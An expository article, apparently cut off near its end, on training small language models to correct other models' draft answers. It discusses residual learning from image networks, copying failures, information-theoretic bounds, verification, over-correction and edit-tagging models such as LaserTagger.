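# Residual correction of language model outputs as a learning problem

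## What a corrector learns and where the residual idea comes from

A corrector is a language model that takes a question and a draft answer and writes a better answer. The draft usually comes from another model, often a much larger one. Developers use correctors to make answers safer or more helpful, or to repair faulty reasoning, without retraining the model that produced the draft. If most of a draft is already right, the corrector has less to work out, and a small model might be enough, depending on what it has to learn.

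Suppose someone asks why the Moon has phases. The table splits a draft answer and its correction into three pieces.

| Draft | Improved answer | |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon shows phases because | The Moon shows phases because | copied |
| the Earth's shadow falls on it. | we see its sunlit half from a changing angle. | changed |
| The full cycle takes about 29.5 days. | The full cycle takes about 29.5 days. | copied |

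The model that wrote the left-hand column is the generator, or upstream model, and the draft is its answer before any correction. The corrector is a separate model that receives the question and the draft and writes the final answer. Its unit of training data is a draft–correction pair, which contains the question, the draft and the improved answer. The residual is the difference between the draft and the improved answer. Here, the residual is the replacement of six words with nine, and the corrector only needs to copy the other twelve.

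If the draft had given the right cause, the best improved answer would have been the draft itself. A training example in which the draft and the improved answer are the same is called an identity pair, and a corrector that returns its draft unchanged performs the identity mapping.

Real residuals vary widely in size. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a corrector for helpfulness and harmlessness and includes examples of its output. In one, a user had built a shelf from odd parts. The corrector kept the draft's first three sentences word for word and wrote a new ending, which finishes with a very long, ungrammatical sentence. In another, a parent had caught a daughter watching forbidden videos, and the draft was one sentence advising the parent to take away her tablet. The corrector wrote a whole paragraph that reuses almost none of the draft's wording, so the residual is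 nearly the entire answer and correcting is close to writing from scratch.

### How the draft reaches the corrector

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training uses existing text, so the right next token is always known. The loss for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right one, so it is near zero when that probability is near one and grows as the probability falls. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the average loss. To write, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

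For a model that answers questions directly, the loss on a whole answer is

−log P(answer | question),

which is the sum of the losses on its tokens, each predicted from the question and the tokens before it. For a corrector it is

−log P(improved answer | question, draft).

The corrector takes the draft as additional text to condition on. Ji and colleagues put the draft in the prompt with the question, after an instruction to edit the pair to make it more helpful and harmless. They describe the whole procedure as a one-line change to ordinary fine-tuning code.

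This loss weights copied and changed tokens equally. If we count words as tokens, 12 of the 21 terms in the Moon example reward copying, and the other nine reward supplying the right cause.

### Residual learning in image networks

The word "residual" comes from image recognition. An image network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes an array of numbers, multiplies it by weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. Adding layers had generally helped, up to a point. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The 34-layer network did worse, with 28.54% of its first guesses wrong on the validation images, compared with 27.94% for the 18-layer network.

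The gap is small. The 34-layer network also had the higher error on the training images throughout training, so the cause was not overfitting, where a network fits its training images too closely and does badly on new ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images, a plain 110-layer network had an error above 60%.

This should not happen, because adding 16 layers that each pass their input through unchanged to the trained 18-layer network would give a 34-layer network with exactly the same error. Training fails to find this solution or a better one, and tripling the number of training steps did not help. He and colleagues call this the degradation problem.

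Their remedy changes what the layers have to produce. Let H(x) be the mapping that a few consecutive layers ought to perform on their input x. In a plain network the layers must produce H(x) themselves. A residual block adds a shortcut, a connection that carries x around the layers and adds it to their output. The layers then have to supply only F(x) = H(x) − x, and the block as a whole gives

H(x) = F(x) + x.

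With two layers, F(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are the layers' weights and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. If the block should ideally leave its input unchanged, then H(x) = x and F(x) must be zero, which weights of zero achieve. If the best mapping is only close to the identity, small weights are enough. Two plain layers would instead need particular nonzero weights that make W₂σ(W₁x) equal x for every input they receive. Such weights can exist, but He and colleagues suspected that training struggled to find them.

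| Layers | Plain network, validation error | Residual network, validation error |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

With shortcuts, the extra depth helped. Layers in residual networks also generally had smaller outputs than layers in plain networks, which fits the idea that the useful F is often near zero. He et al. concede that the identity is unlikely to be the best mapping in practice. They claim only that it is a better reference point than zero when the best mapping is closer to the identity than to zero.

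These shortcuts add no weights, so each row of the table compares two networks of equal size. The experiment is good evidence that a residual form is easier to train, but it doesn't test whether a smaller network could perform as well as a larger one. The case for small correctors therefore needs other evidence.

### The question of vanishing gradients

Ji and colleagues compare their training method to residual networks, whose purpose, they say, is to mitigate the vanishing gradient problem. A gradient measures how much the loss would change if a weight changed slightly, and training uses it to adjust that weight. For an early layer, the calculation multiplies the effects of all the layers above it. If each factor is 0.9, only about half a percent of the signal remains after fifty layers, and the early layers hardly learn.

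The 2015 paper argues that vanishing gradients were "unlikely" to have caused the degradation. Its plain networks used batch normalisation, a rescaling step between layers that keeps signals from dying out, and Kaiming He and colleagues checked that the gradients had healthy sizes. They guessed that deep plain networks might converge extremely slowly, but left the reason open.

Better support for the Aligner reading comes from a follow-up by the same team. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, write out what happens when blocks follow one another. If nothing but addition happens on the shortcut path, the output of the last block is the input of the first plus everything the blocks added on the way:

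x_L = x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₁) + … + F_L(x_{L−1}).

The gradient of the loss E at the first block is then

∂E/∂x₀ = ∂E/∂x_L · (1 + the combined effect of x₀ on all the F terms).

The 1 comes from the shortcuts. This term carries the gradient back without passing through any weights, so the gradient does not vanish even if the weights are tiny. Experiments on a 110-layer network support this. With its shortcuts intact, the network had 6.61% test error on CIFAR-10. Without them, the error was above 20%, which the paper records as a failure. The network also failed when the signal on each shortcut was halved and the layers' own output was left at full strength. It has 54 blocks, so the direct signal was halved 54 times.

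Ji and colleagues credit residual networks with a property they do have, but the 2015 paper set out to solve a different problem. Its original argument matters more for a corrector, because a draft does not pass through a hundred correctors in a row. The residual idea might give the corrector a good reference point, with the draft in the place of x.

### Where the analogy with text breaks

A residual block adds its input x to the output of its layers, so with all its weights at zero it returns x unchanged. An ordinary language model with all its weights at zero gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability, whatever draft is in the prompt, because no connection copies the draft directly to the output. A corrector built this way therefore has to generate every token of the final answer, including the ones it should leave unchanged.

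The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, also contains many residual connections. These carry the internal numbers for one position in the text from one layer to the next, but they do not carry the draft's next word to the place where the corrector needs it.

H(x) − x also requires subtraction, which isn't defined for text. A residual block's input and output are arrays of the same shape, but the improved Moon answer is three words longer than its draft. The added words shift everything after the change, so the corrector has to keep track of its position in the draft.

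A text corrector therefore has to learn its shortcut, and the image experiments suggest that this might make training harder. In the 2016 paper, He and colleagues replaced the fixed shortcuts of the 110-layer network with small trainable layers (1×1 convolutions) that could have learned the identity exactly. Test error rose from 6.61% to 12.22%, and training error rose too, so the network did worse because it was harder to train, not because it lacked capacity. However, in the 34-layer ImageNet network of 2015, using trainable shortcuts throughout gave a slightly lower error than fixed ones, at 24.19% against 25.03%. An image network trained from scratch is also very different from a pretrained language model, which has already learned a good deal about copying.

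Much of that copying seems to rest on induction heads, which *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes as a central copying mechanism of transformers. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Suppose the corrector has written "The Moon shows phases". An induction head can find "phases" in the draft, followed by "because", and raise the probability of "because". It can also find "phases" in the question, followed by a question mark. Matching a longer stretch of context identifies the right occurrence here, but it may not in a text with many repeats.

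In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness directly by asking GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce strings well within the length that the models can read. All three failed on a substantial fraction, and accuracy on longer strings often fell well below 50%. In one test, the strings repeated a short block up to a length of 1,000, with some tokens flipped at random, and the models copied less accurately when fewer tokens were flipped. Fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on copying did not fix the problem. The strings were chosen to be hard, though. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) cites other work in which frontier models copied random strings almost flawlessly but failed on long runs of a single character. When asked for 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 once produced 79,984. Ordinary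 prose has few such runs, so these results are more worrying for correctors of code, tables and lists of numbers than for correctors of advice.

*When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports two characteristic mistakes that models make when reproducing passages from contracts, scientific articles and code. A model may drift, putting a plausible but wrong token in the middle of the passage, or it may overrun, copying on after the passage should have ended. In correction, drift damages a part of the draft that was right. In the Moon example, a corrector that overran would keep copying after "because" and reproduce the mistake about the Earth's shadow that it was meant to remove.

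The training objective offers limited protection against copying errors. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that it rewards a low average loss per token, which does not guarantee that a long output is right throughout. A corrector that copies each token correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would reproduce a 500-token draft perfectly in only about 61% of cases. Many errors would be harmless in prose, where one word can often replace another, but stronger models do not necessarily make harmless errors. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) examined the damage that models did to documents over repeated edits. Deletion accounted for 70–73% of the damage for weaker models such as GPT-4o, but only 22–27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. Those two mostly altered content instead, which a reader is less likely to notice.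 The study tested general models given instructions, so a corrector trained on suitable pairs may do better.

Copying also takes time. An ordinary corrector generates the twelve unchanged words of the Moon answer token by token, as it does the nine new ones, so returning a perfect draft takes as many steps as writing it did. Some models avoid this with a built-in copying mechanism. An ordinary corrector has to learn the identity mapping from examples, which is why Ji and colleagues train theirs on identity pairs before training it on corrections.

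## Why correcting a draft may need a smaller model than writing an answer

Ji and colleagues built correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters (weights) and used them to correct the answers of eleven other models, including GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat. They explain only briefly why such a small corrector should be enough. It starts from an existing answer, so it can concentrate on human values instead of on how to answer the question, and this "significantly reduces the requirements on our model capacity". A model's capacity is the complexity of the mappings it can learn, which researchers usually approximate by the number of parameters.

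Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, had already made a similar point. They write the probability of an answer as a sum over all the drafts that might come before it:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(draft | question) · P(answer | question, draft).

The generator supplies P(draft | question) and the corrector supplies P(answer | question, draft), so neither "must solve the full task in one pass". In one example, Jennifer spends 20 minutes a day grooming each of her two dogs, and the problem asks how many hours she spends grooming them in 30 days. The generator wrote a short program that multiplied 20 by 2 and then by 30, which gave the result in minutes. The corrector copied both multiplications and added a division by 60. It had to get the units right, but the draft already contained the plan of the solution.

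Their corrector had 1.3 billion parameters. A generator of the same size solved 8.57% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. When the corrector revised the answers of a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 45.0%. It therefore fixed about 13% of the answers that a much stronger model had got wrong. This is encouraging for small correctors, but the experiment passed on only the wrong drafts, so the corrector could not spoil a right answer and did not have to work out which answers needed attention. The small model might also have solved some of the problems without a draft.

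### What a draft is worth in bits

We can examine this claim using information theory. Let X be the question, Y₀ the draft and Y the target, which is the improved answer. With base-2 logarithms, the loss on a text is its surprise in bits, where a fair coin toss carries one bit. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average surprise of the target under the best possible predictor that has seen the question.

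H(Y|X) is therefore the lowest average loss that any model could reach by writing from the question alone, and H(Y|X,Y₀) is the lowest that any corrector could reach with the draft as well. The difference between them is the conditional mutual information,

H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Y₀) = I(Y;Y₀|X),

which is the number of bits that the draft supplies about the target beyond what the question supplies. It cannot be negative, because the best possible predictor can always ignore a useless draft. How large it is depends on how the target came about.

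### Targets made by editing the draft

For Aligner, GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators revised existing drafts, and left a draft unchanged if it already met the project's principles. A target made this way keeps much of the draft's order, examples and phrasing, most of which nobody could predict from the question alone. For example, an explanation of the Moon's phases can open in hundreds of ways, but once the corrector has the draft, the opening is almost certain. The mutual information between target and draft given the question, I(Y;Y₀|X), is therefore large, and copying the draft predicts most of the target.

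An invented example shows roughly how many fewer bits a correction needs. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and each takes 2 bits on average to predict from the question and the preceding text. Writing it from scratch takes 400 bits. Now suppose the editor replaced ten tokens of a draft. There are about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten positions out of 200, so specifying the positions takes log₂ of that number, or about 54 bits. Assume each replacement takes 5 bits, more than the average token, because editors tend to change the words that carry the content. The ten replacements then take 50 bits, and the whole correction takes about 104.

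| Tokens replaced | Positions | Replacements | Correction in total | Writing from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54 bits | 50 bits | 104 bits | 400 bits |
| 48 | 155 bits | 240 bits | 395 bits | 400 bits |
| 100 | 196 bits | 500 bits | 696 bits | 400 bits |

An ordinary corrector's loss includes the bits needed to specify which positions change, even though it never writes out a list of them. At every token, it divides its probability between copying and changing. If it puts 5% on a change everywhere, each copied token adds 0.07 bits to the loss, and each changed token adds 4.3 bits, not counting the bits needed to specify the replacement. Over 190 copied and ten changed tokens, this comes to about 57 bits. The total is slightly above 54 because this corrector doesn't have the information that there will be exactly ten changes.

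With a hundred replacements, the list of edits takes 696 bits, while a new answer takes 400. An ideal corrector would need no more than 400, since it could ignore the draft and write a new answer. With these figures, a list of edits becomes a bad way to describe the target when the editor changes about a quarter of the tokens. Real edits also tend to come in runs, which take fewer bits to locate. A single run of changed tokens anywhere in the answer takes only about 14 bits to place, however long it is.

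These savings don't necessarily mean that a corrector needs less capacity, because much of the 400 bits is arbitrary wording. A small model that answers the question itself doesn't have to predict which of many good phrasings an editor chose, because any of them would do. A corrector can therefore have a far lower loss than this model without giving better answers, so the two have to be compared on the quality of their answers.

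A small corrector can match a generator of any size by copying its drafts. To do better, it needs to repair one common kind of mistake without damaging much else. A small model writing from scratch has to match everything the generator got right before it can compete. Using a small corrector doesn't make the whole system smaller, because the generator still has to run.

### References written without sight of the draft

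In other training sets, the target is a reference written from the question alone. *DCGC* (2026), for example, trains a model on triples of a problem, a wrong draft and a standard correct solution. The solution isn't an edit of the draft, so the two may share little wording.

If the drafts were not selected for being wrong, the generator's random choices for a given question are unrelated to those of the person who wrote the reference. The reference Y and the draft Y₀ are then independent given the question X, so I(Y;Y₀|X) is zero. A predictor with unlimited capacity that had learned exactly how people answer each question would gain nothing from the draft.

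Selecting wrong drafts changes this a little, because a draft known to be wrong rules out one answer. On a multiple-choice question with four equally likely options, ruling one out reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to about 1.6.

A small model can gain much more than that from a draft. The question "What is 47 × 86?" has only one right answer, so the entropy of the answer given the question is zero. But suppose, in another invented example, that a small model can only narrow products like this one down to 1,000 equally likely candidates. Its log loss on the right answer is then about 10 bits. If it gets drafts that are right 90% of the time and puts 90% of its probability on the draft's number, its average log loss falls to about 1.5 bits. The draft reduces the loss by about 8.5 bits even though, in the ordinary sense, it contains no information beyond what is in the question.

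Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition that fits this case. They replace the best possible predictor with the best one in a limited family 𝒱, which might contain all the models of a certain size and design. The entropy relative to that family is

H_𝒱(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(Y|X) over all predictors f in 𝒱.

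The usable information in an input is the amount by which it reduces this entropy. For a corrector, the relevant quantity is what the draft adds to the question. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional form of the measure, which here becomes

I_𝒱(Y₀→Y|X) = H_𝒱(Y|X) − H_𝒱(Y|X,Y₀).

If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, this quantity equals the ordinary mutual information. If 𝒱 is limited, the two can differ greatly. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with a public key that everyone knows. The encrypted message contains as much information in Shannon's sense as the plain text, because anyone with unlimited computation could recover the plain text from it. A reader with limited computation can use almost none of that information until somebody decrypts the message.

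This is consistent with the data processing inequality, the theorem that computing on data cannot add information about anything else. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing only makes existing information easier to use. A large generator processes the question in much the same way. It does arithmetic that the small model cannot do and supplies facts that are not stored in the small model's weights.

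The definition also implies that a draft gives no usable information to a model too small to make sense of it, or to one that can already work out everything the draft contains. With independent references, a draft should therefore help models of intermediate size most. With edited targets, a draft remains useful however large the model is, since even an unlimited predictor could not guess the draft's accidental wording.

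Researchers can measure usable information in practice by training the same kind of model twice, once with drafts and once without, and comparing the losses on new questions. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of such estimates, which typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples.

### Bits are not parameters

The most basic objection is that entropy measures how unpredictable a target is, while capacity measures how complicated a mapping a model can learn. A string of 200 random digits has an entropy of 664 bits, but a one-line program can produce such strings. By contrast, a Sudoku puzzle with exactly one solution leaves zero entropy in the answer, yet language models can still fail to find it. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested Qwen-2 models on 288 such puzzles on a 4×4 grid. The 7-billion-parameter model solved about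 2% and the 72-billion-parameter model about 9%.

The worked count therefore doesn't estimate model size. A 104-bit correction is about a quarter as long as a 400-bit answer, but it doesn't necessarily need a quarter of the parameters. Usable information partly answers the objection, because it counts only what models of a given size can do, but it has to be measured separately for each size. There seems to be no theorem yet that converts the length of a residual into a number of parameters.

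A short residual can also be difficult. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models, such as GPT-3.5, corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as DeepSeek, a stronger model. It proposes that strong models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to repair. Each model worked on its own drafts, so the result doesn't separate the difficulty of the errors from the skill of the model correcting them. The hypothesis is still plausible, and it would be a problem for small correctors paired with very strong generators. A better generator leaves fewer tokens to replace, but a small model might need far more than 5 bits for each of them.

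### Is it easier to find a mistake than to answer?

A corrector needs roughly the same knowledge to detect that the Earth's shadow does not cause the Moon's phases as it would need to give the right answer itself. Other mistakes are easier to recognise. A corrector can detect an insult in a customer-service reply without any knowledge of the customer's problem, and it can detect that an answer is in minutes when the question asks for hours. Whether correction needs less knowledge than answering depends on which kind of mistake is common.

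Checking an output can be much easier than producing one. Anyone with the public key can check a digital signature, but only the holder of the secret key can sign. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) uses signatures to construct a set of problems where finding a rule that fits labelled examples is easy, but no efficient method can learn to generate new valid examples from old ones. The result assumes that a certain type of signature is secure, and ordinary questions may not resemble these problems.

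Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, come closer to what a corrector has to learn. Their verifier reads a solution step by step and has to name the first faulty step, or accept the solution if there is none. If the right verifier is one of |H| candidates, a learner can reach an error rate of at most ε with probability 1 − δ from

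(1/ε) · (log |H| + log 1/δ)

labelled solutions. The reasoning is short. A candidate with an error rate above ε survives m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, and with enough examples it becomes unlikely that any bad candidate survives. For a million candidates and ε = δ = 0.05, about 340 solutions are enough.

If the set of plausible verifiers is much smaller than the set of plausible solvers, a verifier should take less data to learn, but it is far from certain that this condition holds. Balcan and colleagues describe problems for which checking is computationally easier than generating, but also a special case in which a method for learning one can be turned into a method for learning the other. The number of examples needed also depends heavily on how strict the verifier must be. If it must never accept a faulty solution, and the learner sees only one random correct solution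 per problem, the number of examples can grow in proportion to |H| instead of its logarithm. These results also don't cover repairing the draft, since a verifier only finds the fault.

#### What language models can check

Trained language models give a less favourable picture for small checkers. Song and colleagues define a generation–verification gap for a generator f and a verifier g:

gap(f,g) = score of f's answers after g has filtered them − score of f's answers before filtering.

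In their experiments, the generator wrote 128 answers to each question and the verifier scored each one. The researchers kept the answers with high scores and measured how much accuracy rose. On maths problems, the smallest models did not benefit from checking their own work. With nearly every method of checking, accuracy stayed the same or fell for Llama-2 7B and Qwen-1.5 0.5B, among others, although both could solve some of the problems.

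When one model checked another's output, the gap grew with the verifier's size and shrank with the generator's. Both trends are unfavorable for a small corrector paired with a large generator. Song and colleagues suggest that small verifiers might still be worth using because they need little compute, but they found that a positive gap "cannot always be assured".

Checking a finished sudoku grid is quick, but solving puzzles of arbitrary size is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast method and most experts doubt that one exists. Yet filtering barely changed the accuracy of the Qwen-2 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, while the 72-billion-parameter model gained 17 percentage points. Small models may have seen little sudoku checking in training and lack the reasoning to work out how to do it, even though the task is easy for a short computer program.

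On factual questions, the gap was below one percentage point at every model size, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Song and colleagues suspected that a model either has the fact or doesn't, so checking adds little. However, in *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on made-up facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and found that the models consistently learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. Further training on unrelated facts also damaged their ability to produce the fact more than their ability to confirm it. The gap usually closed with enough exposure to a fact.

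The two studies also differ because Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, whereas Davidson and colleagues gave them a right or wrong answer to judge. The second setup is more like a corrector reading a draft it didn't write. A small corrector may therefore recognise a false statement about a moderately well-known subject, though it probably can't help with very obscure ones. Changed facts are a separate risk. After researchers trained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Such a corrector could leave an outdated draft alone even if it would have answered the question correctly.

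#### Recognising is not repairing

A model that can recognise a fact but not recall it can at best delete a wrong statement or make it more cautious. In the bit count, finding the position and choosing the replacement are separate items. *AutoIndexer* (2026), a model trained on sequences of edits, is a small example of the difference. It found the right span in nearly 70% of cases for both deletions and substitutions. But it made an exact repair in 53 of 100 deletions and only 18 of 100 substitutions, which require new words. An inexact substitution may still read well, so the substitution figure probably understates how useful its edits were.

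*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) told models whether their answers to four-option questions were right, so they did not have to detect errors themselves. A model that rules out its wrong answer and guesses among the other three will be right 33.3% of the time. Most of the models did worse than this, and only the strongest showed a real ability to correct. Weaker models benefited from the signal mainly by leaving their right answers alone. The models were not trained for correction, but their results suggest that detecting an error is not always the hardest part of correcting it.

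### Drafts that mislead

The multiplication example assumed a draft that is right 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, the small model assigns most of its probability to a wrong number. Its log loss on the right number is then 13.3 bits, compared with 10 bits without the draft. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes this as negative information for a single example, because the model's loss would have been lower without the input.

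Usable information cannot be negative on average, because the definition by Xu and colleagues requires "optional ignorance", meaning that the family of predictors must always include some that ignore the input. But this guarantee applies only to the best predictor in the family, and training may not find it. Small models seem especially easy to mislead. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in chains of reasoning and tested whether models could recover. Success rates fell by 78.1% on average for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and by 41.7% for larger ones, excluding the reasoning model R1.

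How much harm this does depends on the generator. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) treats correction as a matter of two probabilities. Let p be the share of drafts that are right, k the probability that a right draft stays right and r the probability that a wrong one becomes right. The share of right answers after correction is

p·k + (1 − p)·r.

Suppose a corrector keeps a right draft right with probability k = 0.95 and repairs a wrong one with probability r = 0.3. If 40% of the drafts are right, it raises accuracy to 56%. If 90% are right, it lowers accuracy to 88.5%, because it spoils more right drafts than it repairs wrong ones. Changing a draft that was already right is called over-correction, and when the generator is stronger, less of it is enough to lower accuracy. When 90% of drafts are right, the corrector must preserve at least 96.7% of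 them to break even. Repeating the correction with the same k and r moves accuracy toward r/(1 − k + r), or about 86%, whatever the quality of the first draft.

Training can reduce the danger. Identity pairs teach a corrector to leave good drafts alone, and bad drafts in the training data teach it not to rely on every draft. *DCGC* also trains its model to solve problems without a draft, which gives it a practical way to ignore one. But what a corrector learns may not carry over to drafts from a different generator. The simple guarantee from Balcan and colleagues holds only for solutions from the same source as the training examples. Ji and colleagues trained the Aligner correctors on drafts from open models with up to 33 billion parameters, then applied them to GPT-4 and Claude 2, which may make different kinds of mistakes.

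### Correctors that can already answer

Aligner's correctors began as Gemma-2B and Llama2, pretrained language models that could already write an answer to most questions. Much of their capacity is used for grammar and general knowledge, so their size is weak evidence of how much capacity correction needs by itself. A corrector might even use the draft only as a hint and answer the question again from its own knowledge. In that case, crediting its success to the simplicity of correction would be misleading.

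Ji and colleagues have some evidence that a corrector uses the draft and adjusts how closely it follows it. They looked at the activity inside a 7-billion-parameter corrector and concluded that its early layers determine how much of the draft to keep, while later layers carry out the change. They could move the corrector between copying and heavy rewriting by strengthening or weakening the corresponding pattern of activity. They call this mechanism simpler than going directly from a question to a good answer, but the experiment doesn't measure how large a model has to be to do it.

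A pretrained model also still has to learn to correct. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) studied a model that produces output to be rendered as an image, then revises that output to bring the image closer to a target. Before the main training, the model's first attempts were already good, but its revisions made the images less similar to the target on average by all four measures. Answering and improving an answer are at least partly separate skills, so a small model that generates good answers may still be poor at correcting drafts.

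To find out what the draft contributes, researchers have to train the same pretrained model on the same targets with and without drafts. *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs* (2023) did this for grammar correction. The model trained with drafts scored 3 points higher than the one without at 250 million parameters, and 0.5 points higher at 11 billion.

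## Models that copy by construction: edit tagging and its successors

A text model can come close to the fixed shortcut of a residual network by producing a list of edits instead of a new text, because an empty list leaves the draft unchanged. Researchers at Google and Facebook built several such models in 2019 and 2020, mainly for small changes such as correcting grammar. They also compared them with models that regenerate the whole text, so this work shows fairly directly how useful it is to copy by default.

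### How LaserTagger edits a sentence

*Encode, Tag, Realize* (Malmi, Krause and colleagues, 2019) describes LaserTagger, a model that works in the three steps of the title. First, BERT, a pretrained model that reads text in both directions, turns each input token into an array of numbers. A small decoder then gives each token a tag. Finally, a few fixed rules apply the tags to produce the output text.

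Each tag consists of KEEP or DELETE and a phrase, usually empty, to insert before the token. With 500 phrases to choose from, there are about 1,000 possible tags. Suppose the task is to merge two sentences, "The Moon makes no light. It reflects sunlight."

| Input tokens | Tag on each token | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon makes no light | KEEP | The Moon makes no light |
| . | DELETE | |
| It | KEEP, with ", but" before it | , but it |
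| reflects sunlight . | KEEP | reflects sunlight. |

The rules also adjust capital letters at sentence boundaries, so "It" becomes "it".

The phrase ", but" is available because it is one of the most common additions in the training data. To build the phrase list, Malmi and colleagues align each training input with its target by finding the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order. The target words outside this series form the phrases that the model would have to add. Malmi and colleagues count how many examples need each phrase and keep the 500 most frequent. They also considered adding phrases one at a time, choosing the one that made the most new targets reachable, but this works badly for pairs such as brackets, because an opening bracket is almost useless without a closing one.

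LaserTagger's training excludes any example whose target needs a phrase that isn't on its list of 500. Those phrases were enough to reproduce 85% of the training targets for merging sentences, 40% for grammar correction and 31% for splitting long sentences.

To return a text unchanged, the model predicts KEEP for every token, whereas an ordinary model has to pick each copied word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. An output layer that always favours KEEP would copy perfectly even if all the other weights were zero. The decoder also receives the vector for the current token directly, so it doesn't have to track its place in the input. Malmi and colleagues tried a decoder that had to find the relevant token itself, and it learned more slowly and performed worse.

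### What the copying default saves

The main comparison is with a sequence-to-sequence model, which writes the whole output token by token and whose encoder starts from the same BERT weights as LaserTagger's. Both models merge sentences from Wikipedia and are scored by the share of outputs that match the target exactly. *Felix* (Mallinson, Severyn and colleagues, 2020) reports these scores for training sets of different sizes, along with those of its own, more flexible edit model.

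| Training examples | Sequence-to-sequence | LaserTagger | Felix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500,000 | 53.6% | 53.8% | 61.3% |
| 450,000 | 52.8% | 47.3% | 52.9% |
| 45,000 | 43.7% | 38.5% | 45.5% |
| 4,500 | 0.0% | 25.7% | 36.9% |
| 450 | 0.0% | 12.3% | 17.0% |

With 45,000 training examples, the sequence-to-sequence model was still about five points ahead of LaserTagger. With 4,500, it produced none of the target outputs exactly, while LaserTagger produced a quarter of them. On splitting sentences, Malmi and colleagues found that LaserTagger did better when there were fewer than roughly 10,000 examples. With only 29 examples, their smallest training set for that task, LaserTagger still matched 5.2% of the test targets exactly.

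This is good evidence that a copying default saves data, but the default may not account for the whole gap. The sequence-to-sequence decoder started without pretraining, so it had to learn to write English from the same few thousand examples. But pretraining the decoder didn't solve the problem, since BERT2BERT, a stronger model whose decoder was also pretrained, reached only 3.4% with 4,500 examples. The gap is probably smaller for current correctors, which start from fully pretrained models.

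The results for grammar correction were similar. With fewer than 4,000 training sentences, 47% of LaserTagger's changes matched the reference corrections, compared with 6% for the sequence-to-sequence model. The sequence-to-sequence model over-corrected severely. The rest of its changes were wrong or unnecessary, such as replacing "Tobacco smokers" with "anthropology smokers". But more training data can make up for the lack of a copy operation. The best system on this task rewrote whole sentences and did much better than LaserTagger, after training on an extra 100 million artificial examples and 2 million Wikipedia edits.

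There is also a little evidence that built-in copying allows a much smaller decoder. With the full training set, LaserTagger with a 1-layer decoder scored about the same as the sequence-to-sequence model with a 12-layer decoder. When Malmi and colleagues cut the sequence-to-sequence decoder to one layer, the model's accuracy became very poor. However, both models used the same 12-layer encoder, so the comparison doesn't show that reading the input and finding what to change needs less capacity.

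### Edits that LaserTagger cannot make

To correct the Moon answer from the first section, a model has to add "we see its sunlit half from a changing angle". LaserTagger could delete the wrong cause, but it could not add this explanation because its list of 500 common phrases would not contain it.

LaserTagger also has no general way to move words, except by deleting them in one place and inserting them in another, which works only if they are in its phrase vocabulary. About 10.5% of the sentence-merging examples need the two sentences in the opposite order, so Malmi and colleagues added a special SWAP tag. Without this tag, the score fell from 53.8% to 46.4%.

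Both kinds of model sometimes reversed the meaning of a sentence, even though their possible edits were limited. In one case, just three deletions turned "postal service was in no way responsible" into "postal service was responsible".

These limits matter more when the input is another system's draft. In automatic post-editing, a model receives an English sentence and its machine translation into German, and must improve the translation. The usual score is the translation error rate. It counts the edits per 100 words needed to turn the output into the reference, so lower is better.

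| System | Translation error rate |
|---|---|
| Draft left unchanged | 24.5 |
| LaserTagger | 24.3 |
| Ordinary transformer | 22.1 |
| Levenshtein Transformer | 21.9 |
| Felix | 21.9 |

LaserTagger barely improved on doing nothing. Its tags could reproduce only 35% of the training targets.

#### Felix: pointers and blanks

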